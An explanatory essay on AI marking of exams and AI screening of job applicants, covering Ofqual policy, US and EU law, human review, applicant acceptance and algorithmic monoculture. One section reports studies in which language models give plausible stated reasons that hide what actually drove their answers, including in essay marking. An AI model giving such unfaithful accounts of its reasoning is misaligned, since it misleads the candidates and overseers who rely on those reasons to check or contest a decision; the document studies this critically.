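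In January 2026, Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) added that students must be able to challenge a mark, and that this is harder when the explanation for the mark may be unreliable or missing. Bauckham, the chief regulator, writes in *Ofqual boss* (2026) that even a "technically perfect" system fails if people don't know who is responsible for its mistakes. Williamson's working paper, *Principles of AI use in marking*, says that exam boards must take all the admissible evidence into account, but that without further tests a board could not rule out that an LLM had based a mark on only the first half of an answer.

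An English review does not depend on the first examiner's reasons, which weakens the argument about appeals. The reviewer can judge from the script and the mark scheme whether the mark is defensible, and could do so just as well if a program had given it. Texas already pays people to re-mark answers that its program scored first.

Reviews would still become harder in other ways. Williamson warns that if boards stopped employing teachers as examiners, fewer people would have the experience needed to check a mark. If one examiner misreads the mark scheme, a board can recheck that examiner's scripts, but a program that makes the same mistake may give thousands of candidates the wrong mark. A review corrects only the marks of those who ask. After the failure in Massachusetts, the contractor had to look for the other affected essays itself.

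Williamson also discusses whether regulators hold AI to a double standard. Zerilli and colleagues argue that human decisions are about as opaque as those of neural networks, since nobody can inspect an examiner's brain. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure replies that this comparison ignores the institution an examiner works within, which trains markers, monitors them and corrects their errors because individual judgement is fallible. That is a good reason to demand the same safeguards for AI, but a weaker reason to insist that a person give every mark, because a board can also monitor a program and check its work.

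On 16 July 2026 Ofqual published an update to its AI policy. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* quotes the notice as saying that "our regulatory approach remains the same". The assessment industry read the update as encouragement. The e-Assessment Association, the industry's membership body, says in *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* that the debate is no longer about whether AI has a place in assessment. It points out that human markers get tired and drift from the standard, and it describes a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks more than 91% of the time. That system sent answers to people when its confidence was low and recorded every decision. RM, which sells an exam platform and is adding AI marking to it, says in *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* that some countries want to move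 faster than Ofqual's rules seem to permit.

The point about human markers is fair, as the evidence on marking showed. But 91% agreement leaves up to 900 disagreements in every 10,000 answers, and the association doesn't say how large they were. A record of each decision could show a candidate which version of the program marked an answer and whether a person looked at it, but not why the answer got 3 marks instead of 5.

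Ofqual has yet to settle how much human involvement is enough. Williamson describes arrangements that range from a second human marker for every script to experts who only monitor the statistics of machine-marked questions. In the monitoring arrangement, no person judges a candidate's work before the candidate gets a grade.

### Are an LLM's stated reasons the real ones?

An LLM can write a paragraph of reasons for any mark, but it generates them in the same way as it generates the mark, so they may not explain how it reached that mark. Reasons it writes after the mark cannot have caused it. If the LLM writes the reasons first, they can influence the mark, but so can features of the work that it leaves out of the reasons.

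Williamson cites an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023), *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They showed models example questions in which the right answer was always option A, then asked new questions. The models became more likely to choose A, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers read 426 such explanations, only one of which mentioned the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models that reason at length before answering, using questions with hints slipped into them. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The rates may differ for newer models, but the experiments show that sounding sensible is not evidence that an explanation is accurate.

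The same problem arises in marking. Naismith and colleagues, quoted by Williamson, studied GPT-4 as an essay marker and warn that its rationales "may not accurately reflect the process used to assign the ratings". Suppose an LLM gives Ruth's economics essay 14 because her sentences are short, but writes that her evaluation of the evidence is thin. Most essays that get 14 have some thin evaluation, so the criticism may well be true. Ruth would then spend her appeal defending her evaluation, and the cause of the mark would never come up. Guo's conference papers are another example, since an older model had accepted many of them despite faults that were mostly real.

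Simpler programs are easier to explain. With the regression formula in the second section, anyone could work out that Ruth's two spelling errors lowered her score by one mark. Williamson's comparison of marking systems lists only these older, feature-based programs as fully interpretable by experts. Researchers have methods for estimating which words influenced a neural network's score, but many of these use a second model to explain the first, and that explanation can be wrong.

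A more reliable way to find the cause of a score is to change one thing and score the work again:

effect = score of the corrected CV − score of the original CV

To test the bookkeeper's misread CV, the firm would change four months to four years and leave everything else the same. If her score rose from 68 to 74, the misread date had lowered it by six points, whatever reasons the LLM had given. Random variation between runs complicates the test. If repeated scores for the same CV have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points, so chance could easily produce or hide a two-point effect. Averaging 16 runs of each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 0.7 points.

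The firm needs the same version of the model to run the test, and the vendor may have withdrawn it. The result shows only which facts affected the score, not whether they should have. An applicant can't run the test, so it helps only if the law or the firm's own policy requires the firm to run it.

### American law on hiring scores

No general federal law entitles rejected applicants to reasons, so they have used laws written for other problems, mainly discrimination and inaccurate background checks.

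In the best-known case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him. Some rejections allegedly came within hours. Workday denies wrongdoing. It says its tools assess qualifications, not protected characteristics, and that its customers control how they sort and reject applicants.

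Workday was not the employer in any of these cases, so the court had to decide whether the applicants could sue it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because, on the facts alleged, employers had delegated part of a traditional hiring task to its software, which recommended some candidates and rejected others. She rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let the case continue on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group.

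In 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a nationwide collective. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through Workday's software in the relevant period. That figure probably includes many applications that a recruiter read and turned down, so it doesn't show how many the AI rejected.

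In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as HR Dive reported. She dismissed the claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs rewrite them. In June she allowed the rewritten claims to proceed. She allowed the California claims because the plaintiffs allege that Workday directed its conduct from its headquarters there. The disability claim now alleges that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment as proxies for ill health. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* adds that she dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

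None of these rulings establishes that Workday's tools discriminate. When a company asks a court to dismiss a claim, the judge assumes the allegations are true and considers whether the law would then offer a remedy. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up the March order as "not much, carry on". The plaintiffs asked the court in September 2026 to certify a class action, and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

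Even a complete victory for Mobley would do little for someone with an ordinary scoring error. A disparate-impact claim requires a pattern across a protected group, so the bookkeeper whom the software misread would have no claim unless it also made such mistakes more often for a group such as older applicants. The lawsuit has been more useful for getting information, because plaintiffs can question a company's witnesses. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness's testimony that the company's recruiting software received more than 356 million applications in 2024.

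*Kistler v. Eightfold* deals more directly with individual errors. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the hiring software company Eightfold AI in January 2026. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold gathers data about applicants from sources such as social media and scores them from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". It also alleges that employers often discard low scorers before anyone reads their applications, and that applicants have no meaningful chance to see or dispute the resulting report. Eightfold has said it does "not scrape social media and the like", according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*.

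The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders and employers. Under the Act, a consumer report is a communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on matters such as a person's character, reputation or "personal characteristics", and that someone uses or expects to use in deciding on credit, insurance or a job. A consumer reporting agency is a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others. The plaintiffs argue that a match score is a consumer report and that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency.

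Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026, arguing that it only makes software with which employers analyse, for their own use, information that applicants have provided (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The source of the data may matter a great deal, because a program that compares an applicant's CV with the job description looks like the employer's own tool, but looks more like a background check if it also adds facts about the applicant from elsewhere. The complaint relies on 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that made a similar distinction, but the bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025.

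If the plaintiffs win, applicants will gain several of the five steps. Before rejecting someone because of a consumer report, an employer has to give that person a copy and a chance to respond, then send another notice if it goes ahead. The agency has to investigate disputed information, normally within 30 days. The bookkeeper could get her dates corrected this way. The score itself would be harder to dispute, because a prediction of success is not clearly accurate or inaccurate the way a date is. The Act also exempts "risk scores or predictors" from what an agency must disclose to people who request their files, although the copy the employer provides should include the score if it was part of the report.

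Public employers in the US have a further duty, because the Constitution bars government from taking away a protected job without due process. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, teachers challenged scores that a statistical program had calculated from their pupils' test results. The district could use low scores as grounds for dismissal, but the company that made the program kept its workings secret, so teachers couldn't check their own scores. Errors were also hard to correct, because the program calculated all the scores together and changing one teacher's score could change the others'. In 2017 a federal judge let the due process claim go to trial. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

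The parties settled, so no court finally decided the issue, and the reasoning doesn't cover applicants to private firms. A candidate who fails a licensing exam has a closer case, because the state controls entry to the profession. But several American appeal courts have held that the chance to resit a bar exam is enough protection. Under those rulings, Ruth's remedy for a mismarked 74 would be to take the test again.

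Federal agencies have moved away from disparate-impact cases. A presidential order of April 2025 told them to give such enforcement low priority. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a federal memo of June 2026 arguing that disparate-impact enforcement conflicts with Title VII, the main law against employment discrimination. Applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and neither document changes the statute, but they will more often have to do so without an agency's help.

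Some states and New York City now require more than federal law does. Since January 2026, Illinois law has required employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. New York City's bias-audit law also requires notice, but neither law gives applicants a general right to an explanation of their score. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but replaced it in 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, due to start in January 2027, covers notice of an adverse decision, correction of wrong data and human review.

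From January 2027, California's privacy rules on automated decisions will require larger businesses to notify applicants, explain on request how the program reached its output, and usually offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person. The rules apply only if the program replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A decision counts as human only if the person involved knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the result. Ruth's firm would probably fail that test for the 220 applicants it rejected without anyone reading their applications.

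### European law

Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, people can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them and have errors corrected. The EU's Court of Justice applied these rights to professional exams in 2017, in a case brought by Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The court held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are both personal data. It added that candidates cannot use the right to correction to improve wrong answers afterwards, but could use it if, for example, the examiners had mixed up two scripts.

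Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The law's preamble mentions online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent and decisions necessary for a contract with them. In both cases, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

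In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for a firm to use the word "solely" to avoid the rule by buying a score from a vendor and having a recruiter click "reject". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a lender had then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that the calculation is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the duty to explain the score would fall on the lender alone, which would not have the information that SCHUFA has.

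The court has not applied this reasoning to hiring, but it seems to fit hiring software. For the 220 applicants whose CVs nobody at Ruth's firm read, the ranking was in effect the decision. A firm whose recruiters read every application and often depart from the score would have a better argument that Article 22 does not apply.

A second judgment, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that saying how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is the kind of test described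 above for the misread CV. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, decide school admissions or assess learning as high-risk. Organisations that use them will have to tell the people affected and assign oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it. The Act also gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and exams. The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably have little effect before then. Since February 2025, the Act has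 banned AI that infers emotions at work or in education, with narrow exceptions.

Even then, the Act will not give a candidate the right to a new decision. If she learns that a program ranked her 31st because of a wrong date, she will need the GDPR or national law to make the firm act on the error. It is also less clear whether the education category covers a professional body that examines candidates it has not taught.

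### Does human review change the outcome?

Most of these laws rely on a person to catch the program's mistakes, but in the experiment described earlier, people often followed a racially biased AI's choice of candidates. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), the paper on that experiment, also reports that people selected candidates from different racial groups at equal rates when they had no AI, or one that showed no racial preference. The biased AI influenced some people even when they considered its recommendations poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand increased selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by 13%.

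Professional recruiters can also review AI recommendations carelessly, though they might be more careful than these participants, who had no real vacancy to fill and could not be blamed for a bad hire. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs with AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one, spent less time on the CVs and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. An employer that buys more accurate software may therefore get less careful review of the mistakes that remain.

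People do not always defer to AI advice. In the Ghanaian hiring trial, markers usually rejected GPT-4's advice when it differed from their own mark. One likely reason is that they had already marked the essay, so accepting the advice meant changing their minds. Recruiters who see a ranking before they assess the candidates have no earlier judgment to revise. However, the trial gave little evidence that the markers' choices were better than GPT-4's.

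These experiments concern people who work alongside an AI. A reviewer handling a complaint has a different task, because the candidate has given a reason to think the score is wrong. The English exam reviews suggest that such reviewers do overturn results, though the marks they check were given by people, not a program. No comparable figures exist for hiring, where few applicants know they have a score to challenge.

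Employers and exam boards can make review more effective by giving reviewers enough time to read the original work and having them judge it before they see the AI score. They can also test their reviewers. For example, a firm could swap the scores of a few strong and weak applications before review, count how many of the swapped scores the reviewers correct, and restore the original scores before anyone receives a decision.

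## Do people accept being judged by AI?

"Legitimacy" can mean either that people accept an assessor's authority or that the authority is justified. A survey can show that candidates accept an AI assessor, but whether they should depends on what its scores measure and how the institution uses them. If a firm ranked CVs by length but told applicants that an impartial system had compared their qualifications, most might accept the result even though it wouldn't show who was better qualified.

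Acceptance can mean several things, because people may go through with a process they call unfair. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* surveyed 1,919 American job seekers about AI hiring. On a five-point scale, their belief in its legitimacy averaged 2.85, and their intention to apply to employers that use it averaged 3.24. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway. People who need a job can't be too selective, so a large number of applications is weak evidence that applicants approve of how the employer will judge them.

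### What people look for

Psychologists studied fairness in hiring long before employers used AI. Their field, organisational justice, distinguishes between the fairness of the outcome, of the process and of how the organisation treats people. In 1993 Stephen Gilliland proposed that applicants judge a selection process by a set of rules. The process should be relevant to the job, give applicants a chance to show what they can do, and treat everyone consistently. Applicants should also receive an explanation of the decision and be treated with respect.

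An AI interviewer can be consistent, since it can ask every applicant the same questions. A CV ranking gives applicants little chance to show what they can do, because they can't respond to doubts or add something the program missed. *Rejected by an AI?* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2025) reviews research finding that many applicants also suspect a program can't recognise what is distinctive about them.

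Two main explanations have been given for why people care about the process as well as the result. One is practical: an appeal, for example, can reverse a mistake. The other, which *When algorithms evaluate people* explains, is that people take fair treatment as a sign of their standing with the organisation. The practical explanation can't easily account for a 1990 experiment, cited in the job-seeker study, in which people judged a decision fairer if they had been able to give their opinion, even when it was too late to change anything.

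### What job seekers choose

The job-seeker study tested the two explanations with a 2026 choice experiment. Each person saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The systems varied at random in six ways, including who made the decision and what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected. The table gives the average change in the probability that people chose a system.

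| Change to the system | Effect on choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
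| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | +6.8 |

These job seekers cared about accuracy, but they valued human involvement about as much as preventing the wrongful rejection of 20 in every 100 qualified applicants.

The effect of offering an appeal was nearly the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. The same was true of the opt-out and the audit. If people valued appeals only for correcting mistakes, the effect should have been larger at 30%, when three times as many qualified applicants would have a reason to appeal. This fits the idea that people value such rights partly for what the rights imply about their standing, but it doesn't prove it. The descriptions left out how well the appeals worked, and some people may have doubted that an employer with such an inaccurate system would handle appeals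 any better.

Job seekers also made little distinction between the two kinds of human involvement. When AI only makes suggestions, a human can overrule it on any applicant, but when it screens first, no human sees the applications it rejects, as happened to 220 applicants at Ruth's firm. Job seekers preferred suggestions to screening by just three percentage points, and the gap did not grow with the error rate. They may not have thought through what screening would mean for them if the AI rejected them.

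### How people react to a rejection

Malin and colleagues asked 921 working-age Austrians to imagine applying for a job as a senior marketing manager. In the scenario, the interview went badly, with questions that felt too personal, and they were later rejected by email. Half of the participants read that an AI chatbot had interviewed them and made the selection, and the other half read that a human recruiter had done so. Within each half, some were given no reason for the rejection, while others were told that the successful candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience. All participants then rated the process and their treatment from 1 to 5.

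| | Fairness of the process | Personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no explanation | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| AI, with explanation | 2.10 | 2.21 |
| Human, no explanation | 2.12 | 2.06 |
| Human, with explanation | 2.32 | 2.26 |

All the ratings are low, probably because the story described a bad interview. With an explanation, the AI was rated about as well as a human who gave none. Explanations also improved views of personal treatment more for the AI than for the human. University of Kansas research found that giving a reason also helped, but telling applicants that the AI was unbiased made their reaction worse than saying nothing (*Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*).

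Chao and Choi (2026) found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily from an AI than from a manager. In six experiments, more than 2,500 participants imagined a dispute at work, such as a colleague taking credit for their work, with a bonus or promotion at stake. When the decision went in their favour, they considered it equally fair from a manager or an AI. When it went against them, they considered it fairer from the AI and were less inclined to challenge it, because they believed an AI was more impartial. The difference disappeared when the researchers reminded participants that algorithms often reproduce human biases.

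The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different situations. In a dispute between colleagues, people worry that the manager will take sides, so neutrality matters most. An applicant for a senior job also wants someone to recognise qualities that are hard to quantify. Malin and colleagues cite earlier research in which people considered algorithms less fair for tasks that seem to need human skills, such as subjective judgment.

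A rejection by a person may also hurt for longer. Universität Bielefeld's *Artikel zum Grübeln und Selbstvorwürfen nach menschlicher statt algorithmischer Ablehnung bei Bewerbungen* (2026) reports an experiment on online job rejections in which people rejected by a human brooded and blamed themselves more than those rejected by an algorithm. Their immediate emotions did not differ significantly, but the study was probably too small to rule out a moderate difference. Applicants can dismiss an algorithm's decision as a machine's mistake, which may protect their self-esteem but does not mean that they accept the decision.

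### Candidates who have taken a machine-scored test

Most candidates for PTE Academic, Pearson's automatically scored English test, consider it fair. Richardson, Leaton Gray and colleagues partnered with Pearson to survey about 410 of them in 2021 and 2022 for *Computer-based tests and machine marking*. Of these, 81% knew that AI produced the final score, and 83% called the test fair. Since 47% had scored lower than they expected, at least 30% of all respondents must have done so and still called the test fair.

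The interviews were less favourable. One candidate said the AI would give some points to anyone who kept talking, even if they hadn't heard the question. Another believed their score was higher than their real ability. Some worried that the AI favoured certain accents, although only about 4% of candidates raised bias in the survey. Richardson and colleagues could not verify the claims about gaming and found that many candidates misunderstood what the AI did. A later article on PTE by two of the researchers, Leaton Gray and Popov (2025), reports similarly mixed views. According to a summary by Karjus and colleagues, it found that candidates value consistency but question whether the system captures the finer points of a performance.

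*Test Taker Perspectives* (Barrow, 2025) reports similar figures from Pearson's own survey. Of 663 candidates, 77% agreed that AI-marked tests are fair, reliable and trustworthy, and 81% that AI is more objective than human markers. One of the 20 people interviewed felt calmer because "there's no actual person who can judge me", though many wanted some human involvement, especially in marking speech. But these candidates had taken a trial version that universities did not yet accept, so they had little to lose from a wrong score.

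In 2025, after these surveys, Pearson added human marking to seven PTE question types, according to *How PTE Academic Is Scored* by the test-preparation company GoArno. Pearson's *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* describes human judgement as a reassurance alongside automated scoring. The surveys therefore measured reactions to a more automated test than candidates take now.

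Students' views of AI grading in ordinary courses depend partly on what they compare it with. In *Fairness perceptions of AI in grading systems*, an experiment with 228 South Korean university students, Jones-Jang, Chung and colleagues found that students were generally reluctant to accept AI grading. Students who were unhappy with the current system were less reluctant, as were those who got good grades. In *Humanizing AI Grading*, Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté (2026) studied 27 students in an American programming course, who worried that an AI would miss the context of their work and give it no personal attention. The sample is too small to estimate how common this worry is.

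### Why surveys and behaviour differ

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, which the job-seeker study cites, most Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions. About two-thirds would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Yet in the Philippine hiring experiment, 78% of those who made a choice picked an AI interviewer.

Someone can tell a pollster that they would avoid an employer without losing anything, but a real applicant who does so gives up a chance of a job. A human recruiter would also still judge the Philippine applicants' interviews, so choosing an AI interviewer did not necessarily mean accepting an AI's judgment. Chicago Booth Review mentions that they may have expected the AI to be more objective, wanted a standardised interview or found the AI more convenient, but only the first of these reasons has much to do with trusting an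 AI's judgment.

Real applicants can also dislike the format of an interview more than the use of AI. In the American experiment with recorded interviews, having to make a recording put off far more people than learning that an AI would score it. A survey question about "AI in hiring" can't separate these two objections.

Results also depend on whom researchers ask. Suppose 80% of the 30 applicants whom Ruth's firm interviewed called its process fair, compared with 40% of the 220 it rejected without reading their applications. A survey of the people it interviewed would report 80% approval. Among all applicants, the figure would be

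(0.8 × 30 + 0.4 × 220) / 250 = 45%

In the PTE survey, 59% of candidates had got the score they needed, whereas in most hiring, employers reject nearly all applicants.

### England's A-level grades in 2020

In August 2020 a statistical model set A-level grades in England, and the public rejected it within days. A levels are school-leaving exams that largely determine university places. The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19, so Ofqual asked schools to estimate each student's grade in each subject and rank the students.

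For most classes, the model ignored the teachers' estimated grades and used only their ranking. It calculated how many of each grade a school should receive from the school's results in the previous three years. It then adjusted for the students' earlier results at GCSE, the exams taken at about sixteen. In simplified form:

share getting a grade = school's past share + (share expected from this year's GCSEs − share expected from past years' GCSEs)

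The expected shares came from national data. Suppose a school enters 20 students for economics, and 5% of its earlier students got an A. Nationally, 15% of students with GCSE results like this year's class get an A, compared with 10% of those with results like the earlier classes. The model gives the school 5% + (15% − 10%) = 10%, or two As, which go to the two top-ranked students. The third-ranked student gets a B, even if her teachers were sure she would have earned an A. A further adjustment kept national results close to those of earlier years.

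About 39% of the grades published on 13 August were lower than the teachers' estimates, mostly by one grade. Any method that kept the national standard would have lowered some of the estimates, because the teachers had been generous. Their estimates would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%.

Strong candidates at schools with weak past results had the most to lose. Richardson and colleagues write that the grades were coherent nationally but had "catastrophic consequences" locally, particularly for disadvantaged students. They describe a student who was predicted a much higher grade but received a U, a failing grade, because someone at the same school had received one before. Independent schools, which charge fees, saw their share of A and A* grades rise by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. One reason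 is that the model relied on teachers' estimates for very small classes, which are more common at independent schools.

Students protested, lawyers prepared challenges, and Scotland had already abandoned a similar method. On 17 August the government and Ofqual relented and gave students the higher of the teacher's estimate and the model's grade. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs in September that it had been a mistake to believe the public would ever accept such a method.

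The model read none of the students' work, so the case is weak evidence of how people would react to a program that marked their answers, even though Ofqual now forbids AI as the sole marker. Students mainly objected that they had no chance to perform. The third-ranked economics student could not have earned the A with anything she wrote, because the school's past results and her teachers' ranking had already determined her grade.

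The protests also can't have been a response to the model's measured accuracy, because nobody knew how accurate it was. Ofqual had tested the model by predicting the 2019 results, but it had no teachers' rankings for that year, so it ranked students by their actual exam marks. That probably made the model look more accurate than it was. Public acceptance of the teachers' estimates that replaced the model's grades doesn't show that the estimates were more accurate either, because the change lowered no student's grade and raised many.

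### Can people accept a process that doesn't work?

The choice experiment showed that people care about accuracy when they are told a system's error rate. Real applicants almost never know that rate, and most employers don't either. Applicants therefore have to judge a process by what they can see, such as whether a person is involved, whether they get a reason and whether the assessor seems impartial. An institution can involve a person, give reasons and seem impartial without making better decisions.

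People may accept an AI's decision as fair if a human reviews it, even superficially. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to evaluate legal decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than those by a human. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the human barely examined it. This review closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Courts differ from employers, but a firm could provide similarly minimal review by having a recruiter approve each day's automated rejections in one click.

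Explanations can have the same effect. In Malin and colleagues' study, participants thought the process was fairer when the rejection letter gave a reason, although they could not check whether it was the real one. A firm that adds LLM-written reasons to its rejection emails may get fewer complaints without ranking applicants any more accurately.

People can also reject a process that works well. In 2015 research cited by the job-seeker study, people who saw an algorithm make a mistake stopped using it, even though it was more accurate than the human alternative. In follow-up work, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its results, even when the adjustments were too small to improve them noticeably. These participants were using the algorithm's forecasts, not being judged by it, but their willingness to use it also depended on something other than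 accuracy.

Chao and Choi warn employers that "the primary risk is not rebellion, but resignation". If people challenge an AI's decisions less often because they assume it is impartial, institutions will hear about fewer mistakes like the faulty essay scores that a teacher noticed in Massachusetts.

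## What happens when many institutions use the same few models?

Suppose that a large group of equally qualified graduates each apply to the same ten firms, and each firm accepts 20% of them for interview. If the firms judge independently, the chance that all ten reject a given graduate is

0.8¹⁰ = 0.107

so about 11% of the graduates get no interview. If all ten firms use one identical score with the same cutoff, the same 20% get ten interviews each and the other 80% get none. The firms hold the same number of interviews either way, an average of two per graduate.

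Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many institutions relying on the same or similar algorithms, by analogy with farmland planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. One possible result is that the same people get the same outcome from many institutions, which Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) called outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person*. They suggested that sharing a component, such as training data, could cause this even if the institutions' systems differ. Some universal rejections are justified, and the paper gives the example of people who want to work as lawyers but haven't passed the bar exam.

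### Can a more accurate score leave employers worse off?

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of hiring even if it is more accurate than each firm's own recruiters. In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm uses either its own recruiter's ranking or the algorithm's, which is the same for both firms, and hires the highest-ranked person still available. The recruiters make independent errors, and a given candidate is worth the same to both firms.

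Suppose there are three candidates, worth $20,000, $10,000 and nothing to the firm that hires them. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire, calculated with one of the ranking-error models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use.

| | Firm using the algorithm | Firm using its own recruiter |
|---|---|---|
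| Neither firm buys the algorithm | – | $12,420 |
| One firm buys it | $12,770 | $12,290 |
| Both firms buy it | $12,360 | – |

Each firm does better by buying the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both buy it, they get $12,360 each, less than the $12,420 they would each get if neither did. With a shared ranking, both firms miss the best candidate whenever the algorithm ranks her last, which happens 12.7% of the time. With separate recruiters, the second firm can hire a good candidate whom the first overlooked, and both miss the best one only 11.6% of the time.

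The loss is small here and in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples, where it is about 4% in one and about 0.2% in another, which has three firms. It disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters. Under another standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in one case with 15 candidates a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

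Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms freely choose their sources of advice, the best possible arrangement yields hires worth at most twice as much as those made under the firms' own choices. The proof assumes that each source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly, and the guarantee weakens if sources are systematically biased. A possible loss of half the value is not very reassuring, but it is the worst case. Firms also have a reason to look for different information if they expect it to help them find good candidates their competitors have missed.

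### What is wrong with being shut out everywhere?

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that the harm to applicants lies in the scale of the exclusion. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is being arbitrary, but in their view this does not in itself wrong the people she rejects, because she has no duty to them to pursue her own interests efficiently. Rejecting people for their race would wrong them, but for a reason other than arbitrariness.

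If every employer uses the same software to apply an arbitrary rule, such as one about shoelaces, they will all reject the same applicants. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion from a whole area of life as important as employment limits a person's freedom and opportunities so severely that it needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, and even an accurate one may not have enough, because it is justified only by serving the employers' aims. The usual tests of fairness between groups would not detect the problem, because software can select equal shares of every group and still reject the same individuals every time.

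Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared score doesn't reduce the number of jobs. Suppose 100 graduates compete for one job at each of the ten firms. If the firms all use the same score, 20 graduates get interviews, compared with about 89 if the firms judge independently. But ten graduates get jobs in both cases, because once one firm has hired the top-ranked graduate, the next firm hires someone else. The opening arithmetic therefore describes who gets considered, and using it to estimate unemployment would greatly exaggerate the effect.

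Creel has since argued that the people a shared system excludes could reasonably object to it if a cheap alternative would give more of them a hearing from a person. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a hearing does much for someone who still doesn't get a job, beyond giving them some practice and encouragement. They also doubt that the same people would lose out every year, because a good algorithm would take account of any new experience and qualifications.

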